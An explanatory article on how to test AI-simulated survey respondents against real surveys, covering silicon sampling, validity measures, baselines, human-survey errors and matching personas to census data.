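# Checking AI-simulated survey respondents against real people

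## Simulated respondents and the surveys they are compared with

A simulated respondent is a set of survey answers that a large language model writes in the role of a person a researcher has described to it. (A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues.) Researchers call the description a persona. A silicon sample is a set of simulated respondents that stands for a whole population, such as all adults in the United States. The industry also uses the terms synthetic sampling and synthetic audiences, and according to *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on the forecaster Nate Silver's site, people use these names interchangeably.

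Simulated respondents appeal to researchers largely because they cost less than real ones. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, pays its respondents an average of $11 per survey, according to its *Q&A* on AI and polling. At that rate, a survey of 5,000 people costs about $55,000 in payments alone. For *Out of One, Many*, the paper that gave silicon sampling its name, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) collected 4,083 usable short texts from a language model for $29.

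### From a persona to an answer

A language model takes the text so far and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is more likely than "bananas" to follow "Can you come", but the reverse is true for "Can you eat". To write a reply, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A persona is text placed before the question, and it changes the probabilities of what follows, just as replacing "come" with "eat" does.

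One of their personas is a 29-year-old white man who finished high school, calls himself a strong Republican, feels "extremely good" when he sees the American flag and voted for Donald Trump in 2016. The model receives these facts as answers in a mock interview, which ends with a yes-or-no question about whether he ever attends religious services. In their example, the model answered "yes", but a second run could produce "no" because the program picks each token partly by chance.

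Researchers can therefore ask many times and count the replies, or read the probabilities directly from the model. For the second method, Argyle and colleagues ended each persona with the words "In 2016, I voted for". They added up the probabilities of all tokens that pointed to Trump (his names, "Republican", "conservative", in every spelling), did the same for Hillary Clinton, and rescaled the two sums to total 1. If Trump's tokens came to 0.30 and Clinton's to 0.10, the simulated respondent would have a 75% chance of voting for Trump.

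### Silicon samples, invented panels and digital twins

The names above refer to three different products. In an ordinary silicon sample, the researcher takes the traits of real people from a survey file or a census (age, sex, race, education, region, and often party) and gives the model one person's traits at a time, which is called demographic conditioning. The aim is to reproduce the spread of answers in a group, not the answers of each person in it.

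A cheaper product is the invented persona panel, in which the model makes up the respondents as well as their answers. A user might ask for twenty undecided voters in Ohio, but nothing ensures that the panel matches the real mix of voters there. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that language models reproduce average behaviour well but outliers badly, and that outliers matter a great deal in politics because they sway other people.

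A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's answers or from an interview with that person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) drew its twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a 41-year study that collected over 900 answers from each of more than 28,000 people in 2023 alone. A twin should match a particular person's answers, so it can be wrong in a way that a silicon sample cannot. It also raises the hardest privacy questions of the three. Sellers do not always distinguish between the terms, so a buyer has to ask what information went into the persona and whether it is based on a real person.

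### How a real survey earns trust

A thousand people can represent a country only if they are chosen by a sound method. In probability sampling, the pollster selects the respondents, and nearly every adult has a chance of being chosen. Pew, for example, picks addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and writes to them by post, so nobody can sign up. Opt-in surveys take volunteers, such as people who respond to an advertisement offering a reward. Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president of methods, says in the Q&A that the two kinds of survey may agree on a question such as presidential approval among all adults, but that opt-in polls have given wrong results for young adults and for rare behaviour, such as support for political violence.

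Random selection also lets the pollster calculate how far chance could have moved the result. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen people answer a question and half of them say yes. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such a result and the true share, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share who said yes and n is the number of people. Here that is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.0158, or 1.6 percentage points. About 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, so the margin of error is 3.1 points either way, and the true share could well be 47% or 53%. For a subgroup of 100 people the margin is 9.8 points, so even a good national poll gives only imprecise estimates for small groups.

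Inviting people at random does not guarantee that those who respond are a random sample. In the February 2026 survey in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 87% of the panel members Pew invited took part. The response rate falls to 3% when Pew also counts people who declined to join the panel or later left it.

Pollsters partly correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents for more and others for less until the sample matches known population totals. If 62% of adults but only 50% of the sample have no university degree, each person without a degree counts as 0.62/0.50 = 1.24 people and each graduate as 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. If 60% of graduates and 40% of the others then say yes to a question, the raw result is 50% yes and the weighted result is 47.6%.

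Weighting reduces precision. With these weights, the 1,000 respondents give about the same precision as 945 randomly chosen ones, a number called the effective sample size. Weighting has the same effect in Pew's surveys. The formula above gives a margin of 1.4 points for the 5,119 respondents in its February survey, but Pew reports 1.6, the margin for roughly 3,750 random respondents. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports a margin of 1.8 points for 3,488 respondents, which corresponds to about 3,000 random ones.

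When applied to a silicon sample, the margin-of-error formula describes only how much the model's output varies from one run to the next. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study of cultural tastes, followed the common practice of generating many simulated answers for each real respondent. It generated 60 for each of 9,249 people, or 554,940 in all, which gives a margin of error of 0.13 points. The model's answers could still differ from the public's by 10 points, and generating another half million would not reduce that difference.

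That distance can be seen only by comparing the model with something outside it. A few facts have benchmark statistics that do not depend on a sample of volunteers, such as census tables of age, sex, education and region, or official election vote counts. Opinions seldom have such benchmarks. A referendum counts votes on a single question, and only from the people who turn out, and most survey questions are never put to a vote. Most opinions therefore have to be checked against a reference survey, a good real survey with its own margin of error.

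### Argyle and colleagues and "algorithmic fidelity"

The method took shape in September 2022, when Argyle and colleagues, six political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, released their paper as a preprint. *Political Analysis* published it in 2023. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that today's systems have long overtaken. They argued that it contained many biases, each typical of some group of people, whereas most critics at the time treated bias in language models as a single defect. The team also argued that the right persona could bring out the right bias. They named this property algorithmic fidelity, meaning the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in the model match those in real groups.

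They began from a known weakness. The people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters, so GPT-3 without a persona reflects a skewed mix. Write B for a person's background and V for the vote. The overall vote share is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

that is, the vote of each kind of person times how common that kind of person is, summed over all kinds. Argyle and colleagues replaced the model's skewed P(B) with the backgrounds of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters. This fixes the mix. It does nothing for P(V | B), the model's answer for a person of a given description, and the authors say plainly that the method works only as far as the model gets that part right.

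They proposed four criteria for fidelity:

1. Readers cannot tell the generated answers from human ones (the "social science Turing test").
2. Readers can infer the persona's traits from the answer ("backward continuity").
3. The answer follows naturally from the persona and the question in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
4. Ideas, demographics and behaviour relate to one another as they do in human data ("pattern correspondence").

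They set no pass mark for any of the four criteria and asked instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups. Text that merely sounds right can satisfy the first three criteria, and only the fourth requires a numerical comparison.

Their first study looked at how people describe the two parties. The researchers wrote a persona for each of 2,107 participants in an earlier survey and had GPT-3 use it to list four words for Democrats and four for Republicans. A young, conservative, upper-class persona described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. Then 2,873 paid evaluators read the human and GPT-3 lists without being told which were which. They judged that people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, a difference that chance could easily explain. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of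 GPT-3's, compared with the 33% expected from blind guessing.

The vote study made the method well known. Each persona contained up to ten facts about one ANES respondent, including party and ideology, and the researchers compared the vote GPT-3 predicted with the one the respondent had reported.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES respondents | Gap in points | Same vote, all | Same vote, strong partisans | Same vote, independents |
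|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | −1.3 | 85% | 97% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | −4.5 | 87% | 97% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | +6.0 | 89% | 97% | 53% |

Argyle and colleagues stressed the person-by-person match, which was high even in 2020, although GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. Two of the three gaps in vote share exceed the 3.1-point margin of error for a random sample of 1,000, so they are not small by a pollster's standard, though Argyle and colleagues called them relatively small. The gap also changed sign between 2016 and 2020, so a correction based on 2016 would have made the 2020 estimate worse. Individual agreement was best in 2020, but the total was furthest off that year. The most likely explanation is that the individual errors mostly cancelled out in 2012 and mostly favoured Trump in 2020.

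The columns on the right show that the accuracy comes mainly from voters with strong party ties. Strong Republicans nearly always vote Republican, so a persona that includes party nearly gives away the answer. For pure independents, the match in 2020 was close to a coin toss. Argyle and colleagues reply, fairly, that political scientists also find independents hard to predict, but these are the voters a campaign would most like to know about.

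In the third study, GPT-3 received eleven of a respondent's answers from the 2016 survey and predicted the twelfth, repeating this for each question and for 4,270 respondents. The researchers then measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The average difference between the human and simulated values was only −0.026, but positive and negative differences cancel out in this average. Other researchers have since reanalysed the study, and their work is relevant to the choice of how to ask the questions. Argyle and colleagues saw the method chiefly as a way to test question wording and find promising hypotheses before paying for human respondents.

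### Who uses it and who objects

Companies already sell simulated survey responses. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a figure on Americans' trust in doctors and nurses without at first labelling it as simulated. The figure came from Aaru, a New York company that simulates respondents. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) describes this case and also reports that the British pollster YouGov bought Yabble, an early seller of synthetic responses, in 2024, that its competitor Savanta now offers clients "Virtual Personas", and that the research company Prime Radiant is building a tool to suggest, street by street, what canvassers should talk about in a UK mayoral election. Gallup is testing simulated responses with the start-up Simile and says it aims to "deepen, not replace" its understanding of people. *Synthetic Customers Earn Their Stripes*, by Bain & Company, a consultancy with an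 interest in the method, reports that simulated consumers closely tracked a human survey about GLP-1 drugs, except where the questions were ambiguous.

Some objections to simulated respondents would remain however accurate the simulations became. Courtney Kennedy argues that polls exist to give people a voice, and that this requires asking them. Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew's policy is to have real people answer its surveys. Even James He, whose company Artificial Societies sells simulated audiences, told Key that anyone active in a democracy should speak to real people.

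Other objections are based on test results. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that accuracy fell sharply for less common groups such as Black Republicans, and that reordering the facts in a persona could move national estimates by ten points or more. In Pew's own test, simulated respondents gave poor estimates of the public mood, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

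Checking only the overall figures can miss errors like these. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee (2024) had ChatGPT adopt various personas and rate eleven social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the ANES, but the answers varied less than real people's do. Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a country has two equally large parties, and 30% of one and 70% of the other support a policy. A simulation in which nobody in the first party and everybody in the second supports it would get the national figure of 50% right but give the wrong answer for three in ten people.

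## Choosing the purpose, the reference survey and the baselines

Whether that simulation failed depends on what its user wanted. It gave the right national figure, which is enough for a newspaper that needed only that, but it would send a party's canvassers to the wrong doors. Because the purpose determines which test matters, the user should settle it before running any model, along with the human survey to compare against and the scores that would count as poor or excellent. Anyone who makes these choices after seeing the results can nearly always find some measure on which the simulation does well.

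### Three kinds of validity

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) sorts the possible tests by the use each one serves. Suppose a researcher builds every persona from a real survey respondent. Yᵢ is respondent i's real answer, Ỹᵢ is the simulated answer, X is the respondents' traits and N is the number of respondents.

Predictive validity is agreement person by person. Its general formula is

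D = (1/N) Σ L(Yᵢ, Ỹᵢ),

where L is a penalty for each miss. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues use the squared difference, so a simulated 2 for a real 3 costs 1 and a simulated 1 costs 4. The average penalty is the mean squared error. This is the test for anyone who wants to fill in missing answers for particular people.

Distributional validity compares the full set of simulated answers with the full set of real ones, regardless of who gave which answer. Bias is the simulated average minus the real one. The SD ratio is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones, and a ratio below 1 means the simulated answers are too alike. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A company that wants to know how many customers love, hate or ignore a product needs this kind of validity.

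Substantive validity holds when an analysis gives the same result on both sets of answers:

A(Y, X) ≈ A(Ỹ, X).

Here A is whatever the researcher plans to do with the data, such as measuring the gap between young and old or ranking countries.

To see whether the three come apart in practice, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues used Special Eurobarometer 554, a 2024 survey on artificial intelligence and work in all 27 EU member states. They kept people aged 18 to 65 who had not retired and computed three scores, each an average of answers on a four-point scale. "General" covers broad views of AI, "Effects" its consequences at work, and "Use" specific practices such as automated recruitment, monitoring and dismissal. The personas contained each person's country, age, job, money worries, trust in institutions and much else, but none of the answers under test. Four language models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok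 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini) then answered for 10,935 people on General and 12,583 on the other two. The best of the four changed with the criterion:

| Criterion | General | Effects | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest mean squared error | Claude, 0.292 | Claude, 0.332 | Claude, 0.437 |
| Highest correlation with the same person's answer | Claude, 0.403 | Gemini, 0.369 | GPT, 0.372 |
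| Smallest bias, in scale points | Gemini, −0.009 | Claude, −0.065 | Claude, −0.255 |
| SD ratio closest to 1 | GPT, 0.852 | Grok, 0.969 | GPT, 0.813 |
| Smallest Wasserstein distance | GPT, 0.119 | GPT, 0.113 | GPT, 0.301 |
| Highest correlation with real country averages | Gemini, 0.727 | Claude, 0.630 | Claude, 0.653 |

Each model ranks first in at least one comparison, so a seller could truthfully advertise a first-place result for any of them. Grok's one win shows how a single measure can mislead. The spread of its Effects answers was almost exactly right, but their average was 0.42 points too low on a scale only three points wide.

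Claude does better on person-by-person error and GPT on the overall distribution, partly because squared error is lower for guesses near the average. Suppose half the people with a certain persona answer 2, the other half answer 4, and nothing in the persona shows which is which. Guessing 3 for everyone gives a squared error of 1 per person. Guessing 2 or 4 at random is right half the time and off by two the other half, so the squared error averages 2. Guessing 3 halves the error but removes all the variation.

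Conventional statistics has the same problem. As a reference, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues fitted four supervised models, which learn the link between traits and answers from people who have already answered, and predicted each respondent with a model fitted to others. The best of them, a random forest, beat every language model on mean squared error (0.246 on General), yet its predictions had less than half the real spread. The reason lies in an identity from probability theory,

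Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The total variation in answers is the variation between kinds of people plus the variation among people of the same kind. A predictor that gives each person the average answer for their kind keeps only the variation between kinds.

The results on substantive validity were better, though uneven. The language models put age and education groups in nearly the right order on General and Effects, with correlations mostly above 0.98, but these are less impressive than they sound because each correlation covers only a handful of groups. The models often got the sizes of the gaps wrong. Grok's differences between education groups on General, for example, were 3.4 times as large as the real ones, so its answers could show which group likes AI more, but not how much more. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, which is fair for the two broad scores.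 But all four models were too negative by at least a quarter of a point on Use, which is closest to the questions an employer or a regulator would ask.

### What a passed test allows

A test covers only the questions it includes, but people rarely use simulated respondents to learn what a survey has already shown. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish three strategies for going beyond the tested questions.

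The most common approach is validate-then-simulate, in which a researcher shows that the model matches people on some questions and then uses it alone on related ones. Hullman and colleagues accept this for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis, because a good match on some questions doesn't guarantee a match on the next. If the test questions and their results were in the model's training text, the score overstates how well the model will do on new questions. Many tests also check only effects that exist. In the largest comparison Hullman and colleagues review, which covers 156 experiments in psychology and management, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

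Even small errors in simulated answers can bias results when they correlate with the trait being studied. Let Z be 1 for graduates and 0 for everyone else, and let ε be the simulated answer minus the real one. The error in the estimated gap between the groups is then Cov(Z, ε)/Var(Z), which for a two-valued trait equals the difference between the groups' average errors. If the model puts support 3 points too high among graduates and 3 points too low among others, the national figure can be nearly correct while the education gap is off by 6 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a computer experiment in which a regression used labels that were 90% correct. The estimate was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

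One version of validate-then-simulate does come with a guarantee. The researcher writes down the complete list of questions of interest, draws some at random, asks real people those questions, and uses their answers to estimate the model's average error over the whole list. With 200 questions on the list, 40 random ones might be enough. The estimate holds even if the model has memorised some of the answers, because memorised questions are as likely to be drawn as any others. However, the estimate does not cover questions outside the list, and it does not show which of the other 160 answers are bad.

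In simulate-then-validate, a team first uses simulated respondents to find confusing wording or to pick the most promising of thirty slogans, and then asks real people about the wording or slogans it kept. The simulation helps the team decide what to test next, but it does not support claims about the public. If the simulation is wrong, the team may drop a good slogan, but no false figure will appear in a news story as a result.

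Hullman and colleagues consider statistical calibration the only one of three strategies suitable for confirmatory claims, and then only under explicit assumptions. Calibration combines the simulated answers with a sample of human answers and uses the human sample to correct the error in the simulated ones. The other two strategies use human data only as a check or a follow-up, not as part of the estimate.

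### Errors in the human survey

All three strategies treat some set of human answers as the truth, but even a good survey can be wrong. Its error can be measured on facts that governments record, as Mercer and Lau (2023) did in a Pew study, *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*. They asked the same questions of six samples of about 5,000 US adults each, three from probability panels and three opt-in, and compared the weighted answers with 28 official benchmarks on voting, health, work and family.

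Their measure, average absolute error, is easy to copy. In an invented example, the four categories of smoking status are 15%, 8%, 19% and 55% in a survey and 9%, 3%, 22% and 63% in the benchmark. The absolute errors are 6, 5, 3 and 8 percentage points, so the average absolute error for that question is 5.5 points. The error of the sample is the mean of these averages over all 28 questions.

The average error was 2.6 points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Chance explains little of either figure, since the standard error for 5,000 random respondents is at most 0.7 points before weighting. Among adults under 30, the error was 3.6 points for the probability panels and 11.2 for the opt-in samples. However, all three probability panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because people who join survey panels are also more likely to vote. Two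 of the three opt-in samples came within a point of the right figure.

Much of the error in opt-in samples comes from what Pew calls bogus respondents, who click through surveys for the reward. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents conducted just after the 2024 US election. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network Pew had made up. Altogether, 18% gave an impossible answer to at least one of four such trap questions.

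Mercer compared three ways of removing bogus respondents. Answering "yes" to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions is one sign of a bogus respondent, and 7% of the sample did so. Dropping everyone who failed a trap question cut that share to 1%, and a commercial screening service cut it to 2%, though it rejected nearly half the sample. Keeping only people whose name and address matched a voter file raised the share to 12%, because many honest people had declined to give their details.

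A survey total can look accurate because errors in the sample offset each other, as happened on the vote question. The unscreened sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris level on 48%, which was right for Harris and 2 points low for Trump. Every screening method made the result less accurate, giving Harris a lead of 3 to 7 points. The honest respondents leaned towards Harris, and the bogus ones tended to say they had voted for Trump, the winner.

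Bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, and these are groups where simulations most need checking. An 8-point gap between simulated and surveyed young adults may therefore come from errors in either the simulation or the survey. A developer who adjusts a model until it matches such a sample trains it to imitate people who did not read the questions.

Commercial panels also disagree with one another. A study led from the London School of Economics gave the same questionnaire to 7,755 people in the UK through seven sampling services. According to Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*, estimates of voting intention differed between services by 10 to 20 points. The study also included simulated respondents from Electric Twin, a company that sells them, and on most questions their results fell within the range of the human ones. The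 paper disclosed, and Lagonsin (2026) reported in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, that Electric Twin paid for the study and that both authors hold shares in the company.

Landing inside a 20-point range is an easy test. If seven panels put a party anywhere from 20% to 40%, any guess between those figures passes, including a guess of 30% made without a model. Lagonsin also reports that weighting by age, gender, education and past vote shrank the differences between services by more than 80%. A claim to be "within the human range" therefore means far more if the range was calculated after weighting, and a buyer should ask whether it was.

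Weighting a sample to the census does not always make it a good reference, however. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared a nationally representative US sample with one from Prolific, a popular site for recruiting study participants. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but its attitudes to AI still differed substantially from those of the representative sample. A probability survey is the better reference if one exists with the same wording, the same population and a similar date. If none exists, comparing with two unrelated opt-in sources at least shows how much of the gap between simulated and real answers could be due to differences between human samples.

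### Setting a floor

A score means little unless you know what a trivial method would get. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated and real answers on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies. It measured accuracy by dividing the average gap between the two answers by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a simulated answer of 6 when the real answer is 5 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.833.

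Random answers scored 0.629 on this measure. If real answers are spread evenly from 1 to 7, random guessing scores 0.62 and answering 4 every time scores 0.71, even though neither uses any information about the respondents. When Peng and colleagues gave the language model a prompt that didn't describe a person, it scored 0.734. Fourteen demographic facts about each person raised the score to 0.746, and a full record of each person's earlier answers raised it only to 0.748.

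Several baselines are worth setting up, each of which isolates a different claim:

| Baseline | How to build it | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Choose each option with equal probability | The answers carry some information |
| Empty persona | Keep the prompt and remove the person | The persona adds something |
| Direct estimate | Ask the model for the percentages | Simulating individuals adds something |
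| Demographics only | Give a few census traits | Richer personal data are worth collecting |
| Average human answer | Give everyone the mean of the other respondents | The simulation tells people apart |
| Supervised model | Fit to some people's answers, predict the rest | The language model adds to ordinary statistics |

The empty-persona baseline must differ from the real test only in leaving out the persona. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) uses identical prompts with and without the demographic clauses. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) has the model answer each question without a persona 500 times, once per sampled respondent, so that both conditions produce the same number of answers.

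The direct estimate, which asks the model for the overall distribution of answers, is easy to produce and can be hard to beat. Prolific surveyed 996 Americans and then simulated them with demographic personas. The personas produced three times the distributional error of the direct estimate, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Prolific earns its money from human respondents, so its commercial interest is opposite to Electric Twin's, but anyone can repeat the comparison in an afternoon.

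More simulations have done worse than the average human answer than any other baseline. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) predicted each participant's answer using the mean of the other participants' answers, then scored these predictions alongside published ones from language models. The mean scored higher in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. One of the four came from the GPT-3 work of Argyle and colleagues, where the mean scored 76.6 on four attitude questions and GPT-3 scored 75.3.

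The Eurobarometer results hide a similar defeat. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues do not list this baseline, but their figures determine it, since

mean squared error = bias² + σ²(1 + s² − 2rs),

where σ² is the variance of the real answers, s the SD ratio and r the correlation. For Claude on General this gives 0.292 = 0.070² + σ² × 0.856, so σ² is 0.335. That is also the error from giving everyone the true average. The corresponding figures are 0.36 for Effects and 0.43 for Use. Only Claude clearly beats the average on General and Effects, and on Use no language model does.

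A good objection to this baseline is that the average human answer isn't available for questions nobody has asked yet, which are the ones a simulation would be useful for. For a new question, the empty persona and the direct estimate are the fair baselines. But if a seller claims to reproduce individual people and offers scores on old questions as proof, the average is a fair baseline too.

Shuffling the simulated answers among people is another check that takes almost no extra work. It leaves the average and the spread unchanged, so any score that remains after shuffling doesn't depend on matching answers to the right individuals. Using data from Peng and colleagues, Ahn and colleagues found that the simulated answers explained 4.4% of people's departure from the average answer. Across 10,000 shuffles, that figure never exceeded 0.04%. The personas did carry real information about individuals,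 but very little.

### Setting a ceiling

No simulation can match a survey perfectly, because even a second survey of real people would not. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, therefore recommends that every benchmark also compare humans with humans. For national percentages, the ceiling is the agreement between two good samples. On a question that splits the public evenly, two random samples of 1,000 people differ by 1.8 points on average. A simulation that gave the exact true share would still miss one such survey by about 1.3 points on average. If a seller reports an average gap of 0.3 points over dozens of evenly split questions, the model most likely had access to the results.

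For simulations of individuals, the accuracy ceiling is how consistently people repeat their own answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), researchers interviewed over 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had them take the same survey twice, two weeks apart. Dividing the simulation's agreement with people's answers by people's agreement with their own earlier answers gives normalised accuracy, the basis of most headline scores for digital twins.

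Take invented numbers. A simulation agrees with people on 0.68 of their answers, and people agree with their own earlier answers on 0.81. Normalised accuracy is 0.68/0.81 = 84%, which sounds close to human. If a baseline that uses nothing about the individual scores 0.60, its normalised accuracy is already 74%. A more informative figure is the share of the distance from floor to ceiling that the simulation covers:

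(0.68 − 0.60) / (0.81 − 0.60) = 0.08 / 0.21 = 38%.

The same calculation can give a negative result on real data. In the test that Ahn and colleagues reconstructed from an earlier study of digital twins, people scored 81.63 against their own earlier answers, the average human answer scored 75.56 and the language model scored 72.65. The normalised accuracies are 92.6% for the average answer and 89.0% for the model, so the model covered none of the distance between the average answer and people's own score.

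Dividing by self-agreement also means that normalised accuracy can exceed 100%. Suppose each person has a usual answer to a yes-or-no question and gives it 90% of the time. Two answers from the same person then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a predictor that always names the usual answer is right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.9/0.82, or about 110%. Careless respondents also raise the ratio by lowering self-agreement. If self-agreement in the invented example fell from 0.81 to 0.72 because people hurried through the second survey, the same simulation's normalised accuracy would rise from 84% to 94%, even though its answers had not improved.

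Ahn and colleagues avoid most of this by subtracting each question's human mean from every answer before scoring, which leaves only how far each person stands above or below it. When the same people answered again about four weeks later, 61.2% of this variation was stable and the rest was noise that no method could predict. The language model explained 5.28% of the variation, about 9% of what was attainable. The same simulated respondents scored 89% on normalised accuracy.

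## Matching the simulated population to the census

A simulated population can go wrong before anyone asks it a question, because it may contain the wrong mix of people. Argyle and colleagues' formula multiplies the mix of people by their answers, and the error in a simulated total splits the same way. Divide the public into cells, such as women in their thirties in Texas. For each cell, let W be its share of the real population, S its share of the personas, p the proportion of its real members who would say yes, and q the proportion of its simulated members who do. Summing over all cells,

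simulated total − true total = Σ (S − W) × q + Σ W × (q − p).

The first sum comes from the mix of people, and a researcher can remove it without interviewing anybody because official statistics supply W. The second sum comes from people's answers and depends on p, which only a survey can supply.

### Where personas come from

Copying real survey respondents, as Argyle and colleagues did, keeps each person's traits together, so every combination of traits belongs to a real person. It also copies the survey's faults. *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used 5,441 respondents from the 2020 ANES, about 59% of whom backed Joe Biden over Donald Trump, though Biden won only 52% of the votes cast for the two. Anyone who copies respondents therefore has to copy their survey weights too, and also needs a survey that recorded the right traits.

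For cases where no such file exists, Sun and colleagues drew each persona's traits one at a time from the totals for the whole group, covering eight traits that included race, age, party, ideology and church attendance. Drawing traits separately ignores the correlations between them. If 35% of a group are Democrats and 35% are conservatives, about 12% of the personas will be conservative Democrats, far more than exist. Even so, GPT-3.5 gave Biden between 56.6% and 58.0% across ten such samples, closer to the respondents' 59% than the 55.6% it gave with personas copied whole. The less realistic personas most likely produced a better total because errors cancelled out. On ten policy questions, the method matched Black respondents and independents much less closely than white respondents.

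Drawing whole records from a census avoids this problem. The US Census Bureau publishes anonymised individual records from the American Community Survey, its large yearly household survey, and each record keeps one person's age, education, job and income together. Many researchers use only the separate totals. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (2026), which deals with election polls, divides each congressional district into 120 cells by age, gender, race and education. It estimates the size of each cell by multiplying the separate shares for the four traits, which treats education as unrelated to age, for example. It also has no cells for people who are not white, Black or Hispanic.

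A census also leaves out much of what a persona needs. *Necessary for What?* (2026) compared the 15 profile fields in a Pew survey with the American Community Survey and found counterparts for ten. The US census does not ask about political party, which accounted for most of GPT-3's success in the vote study, so researchers have to take it from one survey and check it against another.

The third source is the language model itself, which invents whole people for persona panels and can also add details to a census record.

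### One trait at a time

The first check is to count the personas in each group and compare the shares with the census. Suppose 70% of the personas are under 50 and the census figure is 55%. If the personas are weighted like respondents in a real survey, each younger one counts as 0.55/0.70 = 0.79 of a person and each older one as 0.45/0.30 = 1.5.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps between two distributions. Here it is (15 + 15)/2 = 15 points, so the wrong mix could move the result of any yes-or-no question by at most 15 points.

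If a simulated sample has too few people over 50, generating more older personas is usually better than weighting the existing ones. Pollsters have to rely on weights because they can't easily recruit more older respondents.

Researchers should set the pass mark before they compare a simulated population with the census. *ProfileFoundry* (2026), a generator of fictitious people for testing AI agents, averaged the largest gap on each of three traits (age by sex, education and marital status) for each country and set a limit of 7 percentage points on that average. The averages for the US, UK, India, Canada and Australia all exceeded the limit, at between 7.4 and 8.9 points, and the developers reported this. The limit was generous, since a 7-point error in the share of graduates is more than twice the margin of error of a 1,000-person poll.

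### Traits in combination

Single totals can all be right while the people are wrong. In this invented example, both populations are 55% under 50 and 40% graduates:

| Cell | Census | Personas | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 25% | 35% | 0.71 |
| Under 50, no degree | 30% | 20% | 1.50 |
| 50 or over, degree | 15% | 5% | 3.00 |
| 50 or over, no degree | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

The total variation distance between the simulated population and the census is 20 points. Suppose 80% of young graduates and 40% of everyone else support a policy, and the model predicts support exactly in all four age and education groups. True support is 50%, but the simulation gives 54%. Among graduates, it gives 75% instead of 65%. If age and education each shifted support by a fixed amount, regardless of the other, the national total would be right, and a test of that total would not detect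 the wrong mix of age and education.

The next table to check is age by education by region. Six age groups, four levels of education and 17 regions make 408 cells, so 1,000 personas average fewer than three per cell. A check at that level needs a larger set of personas or broader categories.

In April 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA released Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a collection of one million fictitious Korean adults. A statistical program assigned their traits, and a language model then wrote their life stories. The dataset card for an extended edition, *Nemotron-Personas-Korea-Extended*, lists Korea's national statistics portal, Supreme Court, health insurance service and rural economic institute as sources. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found that the original collection closely matched official figures for sex, age and province, but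 its share of people with bachelor's degrees was 7 percentage points too high.

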